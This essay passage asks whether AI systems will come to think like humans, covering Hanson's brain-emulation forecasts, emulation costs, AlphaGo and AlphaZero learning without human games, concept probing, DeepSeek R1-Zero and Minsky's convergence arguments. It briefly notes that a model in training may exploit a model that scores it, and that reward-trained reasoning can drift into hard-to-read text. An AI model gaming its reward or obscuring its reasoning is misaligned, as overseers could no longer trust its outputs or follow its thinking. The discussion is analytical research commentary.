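Mental work is extremely varied, and so are the minds and programs that do it, which suggests a large σ. Hanson therefore expects a long, gradual decline for human-like software. But an advantage that applies equally to every task raises μ without changing σ. He acknowledges this for hardware and thinks fast-improving chips could push biological humans out of most jobs quickly. Emulations would then win many of those jobs back.

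These arguments made Hanson much more confident in *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of emulations. In it, he expected his analysis to be useful for at least 5% of future situations. He later put the chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80%, and offered to bet at even odds. His claim was about a period soon after an emulation becomes as cheap as the median human worker, and he thought the book would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income. But his confidence depended on AI improving gradually, through many small advances, which would leave plenty of work for emulations.

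### Where do trained networks fit?

Hanson's comparison has two main categories, and today's leading AI systems don't belong neatly in either.

| | Human brain | Ordinary software | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it arises | Evolution, then a lifetime of learning | Programmers write it | Training adjusts it automatically |
| Its parts | Densely connected, hard to separate | Mostly separable | Hard to separate |
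| Effect of small damage | Usually minor | Often fatal | Usually minor |
| Software separate from hardware? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning separate from use? | No | Yes | Mostly |

Neural networks resemble brains in the properties that Hanson thinks make brains good at broad tasks. A reader commenting on *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that networks still work well when engineers prune connections, round off numbers or add noise. Training also puts a network of fixed size under something like the pressure Hanson describes in evolution, because new abilities have to share parts of the network with old ones or displace them. Yet networks keep some of the main conveniences of ordinary software, since anyone with the file can copy a network exactly and run it on another machine.

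If integration makes brains good at general work, it could do the same for networks. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) counts such tasks among the evidence that progress has sped up. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

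AI-written code would test Hanson's theory much better than database files do. If networks are integrated the way brains are, their programs should stay easy to modify for about as long as human-written programs do. If their programs rot much faster, networks probably lack something that brains have. Either way, the theory needs a third category.

The broad, tangled jobs that Hanson reserved for brains are still harder for AI. Wiblin describes AI managers running a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, but reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. He treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AI. Hanson may therefore have been roughly right about which jobs AI would take over last, but he seems to have been wrong that those jobs would require a brain.

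Hanson has been slow to change his forecasts. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He described intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, and expected it to improve through many small innovations. After the language model GPT-3 came out, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years. He also thought emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. In an interview for the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he discussed a horizon of 60 to 90 years.

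He reasoned that impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, while the share of the world's income paid for AI's work had stayed tiny. That share is a sensible thing to watch, but it can lag far behind ability, and 2150 now looks much too late.

Hanson has also come to defend a looser kind of resemblance. His essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues that AIs are our descendants even if nobody copies a brain. People give AIs a tendency to value laughter, friendship, art, markets and law because they want to share a world with them, and Hanson expects those AIs to tend to pass these values on to the AIs they help build. On this view, human-like minds could do well without emulation. But the values have to survive competition at every step, and a taste for laughter is the sort of trait Bostrom expects competition to remove.

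### How close is brain emulation?

Hanson's original argument still needs emulations, and researchers are a long way from making one of a human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as matching the original's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

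According to a report co-written by Maximilian Schons, fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Mapping has gone better, and the cost of tracing one neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons has guessed that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, give or take several decades. To meet that budget, the price per neuron would have to fall about a hundredfold or more.

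The most publicised attempt so far is Eon Systems' virtual fruit fly, which the company's chief executive called an upload. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the simulated brain sends only a few signals, such as "turn" or "groom", to a virtual body whose controllers had already learned to imitate a fly's movements. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that three simple rules could replace the brain without much changing Eon's video of the fly: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Hanson advises Eon, but Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that he reposted a complaint from another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth, that the company had claimed an upload without good evidence.

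In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues showed that lifelike behaviour can be misleading. They took the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, and trained a network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of a virtual fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically. The translating network could evidently make up for a completely wrong brain, so a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain behind it is a faithful copy.

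Better maps should help. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system. It includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the body, which Eon's model lacked. Enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. Running that full loop is still a research problem.

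AI may speed all of this up, though probably not enough for emulations to arrive first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about a year or more to produce a human emulation. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on at least one mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. If that is right, emulations will enter an economy in which other AI systems already do most of the mental work. Hanson's point about incumbents would then count against human-like minds.

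Emulations would also be expensive to run. The same essay's central estimate is that each emulation would need 20,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 AI chips, at about $40,000 an hour. An emulation might think up to five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an experienced professional. Customers who specifically want a human can therefore hire one, while others could use the same chips to run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

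Identical chips alone would not make the contest equal, but a leaner program might avoid much of the computation needed to reproduce biology, as with the older estimates that Sotala collected. The essay cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. Its own figure for an emulation is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, which is 300 to 1,000 times higher. If engineers could train a much smaller network to behave just as the emulation does, and costs fell in proportion, an hour of running time would cost between $40 and about $130 instead of $40,000. At the same rates, a leading AI model running on eight to sixteen chips costs $16 to $32 an hour. That gap is small enough that the quality of the software could decide the contest.

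That calculation favors emulations, because memory is the main bottleneck and might not shrink as much as computation does. The essay also expresses doubt that a compressed copy would accurately reproduce how a person's memories and beliefs develop over years. Purpose-built AI would still have an advantage, because it wouldn't inherit a design that evolution had to make out of living cells, much of which does work unrelated to abstract thought.

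### Would emulations stay human?

Several of Hanson's readers have objected that even if emulations become cheap, their owners wouldn't keep them human for long. One commenter at Econlib (2016) doubted that anybody would run a self-driving car on an emulation of the world's best taxi driver. Another suggested copying the most intelligent people, using fast artificial evolution to find which parts made them intelligent and which made them human-like, and then removing the human-like parts.

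A reader of Hanson's blog gave more specific examples. The owner of a help-line emulation would remove its concern for status, so that callers could swear at it all day without upsetting it. The owner of an emulated programmer would remove its sex drive and its desire for personal glory. Computing power costs money, so owners save money by deleting any circuit the work doesn't need.

If the brain is one tangled package, as Hanson's theory of brain code suggests, there may be no separate circuit for pride that an engineer can delete. The programmer's desire for glory may help keep it working on a difficult bug at midnight. Another reader replied that speech and higher thought are valuable in almost any firm, and compared emulations in organisations to cells in a body. Many systems that body cells rely on first evolved in single-celled organisms, and life became more complex when cells joined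 together. The comparison is only partly comforting, because most cells in a body can no longer live on their own.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that an owner could delete quite a lot. But common antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives can impair memory, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Removing part of a brain may therefore be much easier than removing one trait without changing others.

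Trial and error could overcome this, since an owner could test thousands of edits on spare copies without understanding why any of them worked. At $40,000 an hour each, running a thousand copies for one hour would cost $40 million, so the first emulations might stay fairly close to the people they came from. But emulations have to become cheap to compete at all, and as they do, their owners can afford more of these experiments.

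Hanson's own prediction is compatible with this. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* says that brain code may have a long future, but it measures that future in doublings of the economy. Hanson expects an economy with cheap human-level AI to double every few months. At three months each, twenty doublings would take five years.

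## What happened when machines stopped learning from people?

Nobody can yet compare an emulation with a free-form mind, but researchers have made a similar comparison on a small scale with the game of Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Between 2015 and 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind built a series of Go programs that relied less and less on human knowledge. People had been playing the game and collecting advice about it for thousands of years, so there was plenty of human knowledge to use or leave out.

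### From human games to none

AlphaGo, the earliest program in the series, began by copying human experts. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict their moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, the program looked ahead through possible continuations, using the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second to evaluate the positions they led to.

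In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, so although the program had started from human games, it was already departing from how people play.

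In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random settings with only the rules to go on. For any position, its single network produces a probability p for each move and a number v that estimates the result. Before each move the program simulates 1,600 continuations and turns what it finds into improved probabilities, π. Looking ahead usually gives better moves than the network's immediate guess, so the search can act as the network's teacher. When the game ends with result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

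(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large settings. The squared part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner. The rest shrinks as its guesses come closer to what the search recommended, and a better network then makes the next search stronger. Nothing in the formula refers to human play, so the network gains nothing by resembling a person unless the resemblance helps it win.

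AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours of training to overtake the program that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that program, which had trained for several months, by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The 100–0 score overstates the benefit of dropping the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues estimated that a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. To isolate the effect of the human data, they trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It got 60.4% of them right, a record at the time, and predicted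 human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. This is close to a real version of the chess player who must copy a grandmaster.

The match against Master tests something slightly different, because Master learned from human games and then improved by self-play. Its defeat suggests that learning from human games first can limit a program even if it later learns from its own play. The evidence for this is weaker, since Master also used some features that people had designed by hand.

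### Familiar moves and unfamiliar ones

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already familiar to human players. After three hours of training it went greedily for captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory. Without any human examples, it also found *joseki*, the standard corner sequences catalogued by Go experts, and Silver and colleagues showed when five of them first appeared in training. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, but it later came to prefer a variation they hadn't known.

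AlphaGo Zero sometimes learned Go in an odd order. The "ladder", a chain of forced captures that can run across the board, is one of the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned it much later than other basics. The network's design may explain this, since each layer combines only neighbouring points and a ladder can connect opposite corners.

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a more general version, called AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). After four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that evaluated positions using rules human experts had refined. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. In shogi it beat the champion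 program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, searched more like a human than Stockfish did. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, because its network picked out the promising lines. Silver and colleagues called this arguably a more "human-like" approach to search, though a grandmaster considers far fewer positions than either program. AlphaZero also frequently played each of the 12 most common human openings in its training games.

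People started learning from the machines after a free Go engine of the new kind came out in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human decisions in Go had been fairly stable before the release, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved most. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly, which suggests that the engine caused the change.

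The period before 2017 is more useful for judging convergence. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares the moves in 300 years of human Go games with the choices of a program much like AlphaGo Zero. The two agreed more and more often over time, with a steep increase once the public could use such programs. The steep increase came from people learning from the programs. But the earlier rise looks like convergence, since the program had not learned from human games and did not yet exist for the players to learn from.

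Human players were still much weaker than AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 1,600.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

Two players can choose the same move for different reasons. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) therefore looked inside the network for the ideas that human players use. Their team included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

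They needed concepts that a computer could calculate, so they took some from Stockfish's scoring system and wrote another 116 themselves. One concept is whether a player can capture the enemy queen, and another is how freely the pieces can move. For each concept they trained a "probe", a very simple formula that estimates the concept's value from the activity in one layer of the network. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. A probe this simple can't do much chess analysis, so if its estimates are accurate, the network has probably already computed most of the concept. As a check, they tried the probes on the board position alone and on an untrained network, and many of them did badly.

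The trained network had learned many of the human concepts. According to the 2021 preprint of the study, a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The network's implicit values for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled close to the standard ones that beginners learn. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, became important early in training, before king safety and mobility did.

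AlphaZero was trained without human games or any reward for human ideas, so the concepts it shares with human players are some of the best available evidence of convergence in ways of thinking. The strength of that evidence depends on the concept. A queen is worth more than a pawn because the rules let it reach more squares, so any strong player would have to represent that somehow. A match on king safety is stronger evidence, because the rules don't dictate how a player should judge it.

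The match was also incomplete. As AlphaZero became stronger, its later layers fitted Stockfish's measures of threats and material less well. Probes for several pawn concepts did badly throughout, though this may be because the method handles widely spread information poorly and a chessboard has many pawns. The researchers also extracted patterns from the network without using human concepts, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. A successful probe shows that information is available but not that the network uses it. All the test positions also came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to fit.

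*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the figure fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift towards alien representations. The drop may instead occur because the network has to turn a description of the board into a choice of move. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a network may use a fact in one layer and then discard it.

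AlphaZero's first moves also became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over time. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where b bits is the variety you get by choosing evenly among 2ᵇ moves. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves equally likely, which is 4.32 bits, and narrowed to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Recorded human play rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone opened with the same move, to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to between three and four moves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records mostly cover fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

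Some of these differences may come from chance in training rather than from a general difference between humans and machines. In the Ruy Lopez, an old chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider equally good. Of four AlphaZero training runs that started from different random settings, two favored one reply, with probabilities of 86% and 89%, and two favored the other, with probabilities of 89% and 93%. Someone who saw only one run might mistake its strong preference for one that machines share. It helps to know how much such machines differ from each other before calling a difference between a person and a machine alien.

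### Teaching its ideas to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts can't find ideas that humans lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for such ideas. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find candidates, they looked for directions that consistently separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had considered.

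This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. To find useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find new ones, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every thousand candidates would survive both filters.

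Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its answers and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The player who improved most went from none out of 12 to five. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

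With four players, the study is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had simply learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles would help settle this.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that slightly weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice gave White the better position, but it would have been a losing move if Black's king had not been weakened.

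A human player could describe each part of that plan, but the combination is unusual, and so is breaking a rule of thumb about queens. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero forms its own. If they are right, AlphaZero differs from a grandmaster less in which ideas it uses than in when it uses them. But their method would have missed any idea that can't be taught through examples, and those ideas are the best candidates for an alien way of thinking.

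### Is human knowledge a ceiling?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and general methods, mainly search and learning, overtake these programs by using ever more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

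Sutton's bitter lesson is about how to build a system, not what the finished system will be like. AlphaZero started with no value for a rook, yet learned roughly the textbook one. So the bitter lesson can be true even if systems built that way end up thinking much as people do.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can make an AI competent at many things but can't take it beyond what people already know. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a change in a patient's heart rate, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They suggest that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events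 by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newtonian mechanics.

The example supports their claim that imitation limits what a system can believe, but it is less useful for judging whether experience makes minds alien. The people who gave up spirits for Newtonian physics, and later Newtonian physics for quantum mechanics, had much the same brains as their ancestors. Experience corrected their beliefs without giving them a different kind of mind, and it might do the same for a machine.

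### Reasoning without human examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes. Its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning hold models back, partly because people tend to leave out the steps where they check their work. So they took a pretrained model and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They rewarded the model, called R1-Zero, for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but put no limits on what the reasoning contained.

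For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each correct attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. It doesn't separate the steps that mattered from odd phrasing that appeared alongside them, so strange habits could spread even if they do nothing useful.

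During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. In one example, an intermediate version broke off its algebra to write "Wait, wait" and note an "aha moment".

R1-Zero's habit of stopping to check its work looks very human, but it is poor evidence of convergence. AlphaGo Zero started from random settings, whereas R1-Zero started from a model trained on a huge number of web pages and books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this material contained a lot of written reasoning, including answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. They think the pretrained model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out and improved the good ones. If they are right, the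 habit probably came from people, and reinforcement learning made it more common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretraining text, which was mainly in those two languages. Bilingual people mix languages too, so this isn't an alien way of thinking. But it shows that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to keep reasoning readable.

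DeepSeek built R1 to be a model that people would want to use. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that these included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, and later trained the model on general tasks and user preferences.

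| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the human-style examples | R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
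| Preferred answers to general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

With the human-style examples, scores fell by 19 points on the American competition and 30 on the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Later training made up the loss on the American competition, but the finished R1 still scored nine points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and four points lower in science. It was much better at programming and at answering ordinary requests.

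Too much changed between the two models for these scores to isolate the effect of readability on performance. DeepSeek also separately tested the reward for staying in one language and found that it slightly reduced performance. The loss was small enough that DeepSeek accepted it for the sake of its users. A developer whose customers saw only the final answers would have less reason to accept it.

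That reward is also a crude measure of how far reasoning has drifted from ordinary language. It is the share of words that belong to the intended language, so a 1,000-word solution to an English question would score 0.85 if 150 of its words were Chinese. But a solution entirely in English words would score 1, even if the model had come to use those words in senses no reader could guess. A better test would be to put a mistake into the reasoning and see whether a reader could find it.

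### Proofs that people can simplify

A computer can check a formal proof as strictly as it can score a game of Go, but the models that write proofs have learned from human mathematics, much as language models have learned from human writing. If mathematicians can soon simplify a machine's proof, that is one sign that it uses familiar ideas.

It is hard to simplify a proof you can't follow, so if simpler versions appear within days, the mathematicians have probably recognised what the machine did. Such a proof would resemble the queen sacrifice, which a grandmaster missed but could appreciate once AlphaZero had shown it. But mathematicians might instead write new proofs, since knowing that a conjecture is false can make it much easier to find an argument against it. Comparing the central constructions of the machine's proof and the simpler ones would show which had happened. Even if the constructions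 were the same, a model trained on human mathematics could have learned its style of argument from people, so the likeness would be weaker evidence than AlphaZero's piece values.

### Why games may be a special case

Go and chess may make convergence look more likely than it is. People invented these games and kept playing them for centuries, presumably because they reward ideas that a human mind can hold. People would probably have found a game tedious and given it up if strong play depended on a thousand small interactions that nobody could summarise. DeepMind also built in more than the rules. For example, the structure of AlphaGo Zero's network matched the grid of the board, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one.

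Each AlphaZero network also had only one game to play. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same learning method worked for Go, chess and shogi, but that a network trained on one of them can't play another well. A person who takes up Go after years of chess can at least bring some patience and a habit of asking what the opponent wants. AlphaZero's networks had no use for habits that carry over between problems, so we can't learn from them whether a free-form mind with many different jobs would develop the habits humans have.

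Most work also lacks a clear winner, and some decisions, such as whether an airline should go ahead with a merger, can't be practised millions of times. Guo and colleagues write that reliable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks such as writing. When another model does the scoring, the model in training may find ways to exploit it, so DeepSeek relied on human-written data for such tasks and kept the reinforcement learning short. If this remains true, AI systems may move away from human ways of thinking fastest in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, while developers in other fields will keep relying on human examples and judgement.

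## Why might unconstrained minds come to think as humans do?

People invented Go and chess, so AlphaZero's familiar ideas might come from the games rather than from anything minds have in common. A more general argument for convergence starts from limits that every mind faces. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that intelligent aliens would think enough like us to converse with us if they wanted to. He called his arguments "very weak", but aliens are a useful case because they can't have picked up their habits from human books.

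### Things, causes and goals

Minsky's first argument, which he calls "economics", is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so a mind's power depends on how well it manages them. He thinks a mind needs the idea of a thing to manage space and what fills it, and the idea of a goal to manage its time. It also needs the idea of a cause, because it can't control events without learning which actions lead to which results.

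An imaginary critic in the essay asks why aliens couldn't take in whole scenes without dividing them into things. Minsky replies that such a mind could never learn. Fifty features can be combined in about a quadrillion ways (2⁵⁰), so a creature that stored scenes whole would almost never see the same one twice. If it divided scenes into objects instead, it could recognise a tree it had seen before, even in different weather.

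He therefore expects intelligent aliens to break hard problems into subgoals, describe things by their parts, and use symbols for causes. He also expects them to remember similar problems, ration scarce resources, and plan before filling in details. Finally, he expects them to be self-aware, which lets a problem-solver look after its own welfare. He admits he can't prove that every intelligent problem-solver must work through subgoals, but he knows of no other method as powerful.

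Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related claim. They consider an agent in a finite world with fixed rules, which it can see in full. The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probability P that a given action has a given result, with an error of at most

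√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot pulls a lever that sometimes opens a door. It can aim for the door to open at most k times in a long run of pulls, or more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, so the odds implied by its behaviour can be estimated from the value of k at which it switches. If the door opens half the time and the robot does at least 90% as well as possible, the estimate is off by at most about 10 percentage points with 51-step goals and about one point with 5,001-step goals.

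The result doesn't hold for agents that seek only immediate outcomes, since nobody can recover the odds from their choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to less general agents. We now have good reason to think that any mind able to pursue long plans must have a model of its world. But the model may not need to contain anything like Minsky's symbols for things and causes, because the odds for the door could be spread across billions of network settings, none of which stands for a door.

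### Why simple searches find the same ideas

Minsky's second argument, "sparseness", is that for some useful ideas, anything similar is either identical or far more complicated. A search that tries simple ideas first will therefore keep finding the same ones. His evidence comes from an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest possible Turing machines one by one.

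A Turing machine is a very basic kind of computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a long strip of cells, each blank or marked, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The head is always in one of a few states. A table of rules tells it what to do with the cell, which way to move and which state to enter next. This one makes a row of marks longer:

| State | If the cell is blank | If the cell is marked |
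|---|---|---|
| A | Mark it, move left, enter state B | Leave it, move right, stay in state A |
| B | Leave it, move right, enter state A | Leave it, move left, stay in state B |

Suppose the head starts in state A at the left end of a row of three marks. It moves right to the first blank cell, marks it, and returns to the left end in state B. The row now has four marks, and the cycle begins again. Each of the four entries in the table could have been any of eight instructions (two symbols to write, two directions and two next states), so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 machines of this size.

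Minsky and Bobrow found that, among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck in loops. All the others that did anything interesting counted in the same way, by repeatedly making a string one symbol longer. Minsky concludes that a growing mind would come across this way of counting many times before it found a different one.

Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, later did a similar search with slightly different machines, which read their input as a binary number. Of the 4,096 smallest, 17 add one to the number and none adds two. Of the nearly three million machines with three states, 8,934 add one, 14 add two and none adds three. Three-state machines that add one therefore outnumber those that add two by about 640 to one, which strongly supports Minsky's claim about the simplest searches.

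But Wolfram found that those 4,096 machines compute 351 different functions. Most of the machines shuffle digits in ways that have no standard mathematical meaning. So whether nearly every interesting machine does counting depends on what the observer finds interesting, and Minsky already knew that counting was useful. Wolfram also found it quite common for two machines to compute almost the same function, which weakens the claim that simple things that are similar tend to be identical. The number of functions also grows quickly, to about 36,000 for machines with three states. Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in so many ways.

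In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram draws almost the opposite lesson from searches like these. He argues that very simple systems can perform computations as sophisticated as a brain's, so even a swirling storm counts as an alien intelligence. In this sense, most intelligence is nothing like ours. But a storm doesn't have to solve any problems, and a firm choosing a bookkeeping system would only consider systems that can keep books. To predict which minds would win a competition, we only need to look at systems that can do the tasks they would compete on.

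### Why nobody can adjust arithmetic slightly

Arithmetic is Minsky's best example of an idea with no close alternatives. Suppose you try to leave out the number 4, so that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be an even number, and so do 7 and 9. Once you have corrected every sum, you have ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

Or suppose you make 139 equal to 145. Subtracting 139 from both sides gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5, which is normally 9, must also be 3. This is the arithmetic of a clock with six hours. It works for things that repeat in cycles, but a farmer who used it to count sheep couldn't tell six sheep from none.

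Mathematical logic supports Minsky. Logicians have described number systems that obey the usual axioms of arithmetic but contain extra, infinitely large numbers. They have proved that no computer program can do addition in any of these systems. So if an alien's whole numbers obey those axioms and it can add them, its arithmetic is the same as ours.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a concept is certain to carry over from one mind to another. Imagine two minds that make the same predictions about a tank of gas but explain them with different concepts. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals its temperature, and once you know the temperature, examining one portion tells you nothing more about another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a concept that meets both of these conditions can be calculated from whatever the other mind uses to explain how the portions are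 related. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no other kind of concept has this guarantee.

But a mind that tracked every molecule in one portion might never think about the temperature, even though it could calculate it. The economics argument helps explain why a mind would use temperature, since storing one number takes far less memory than storing trillions of positions and speeds. Many situations have no concept that meets both conditions, so minds will often be able to form different concepts.

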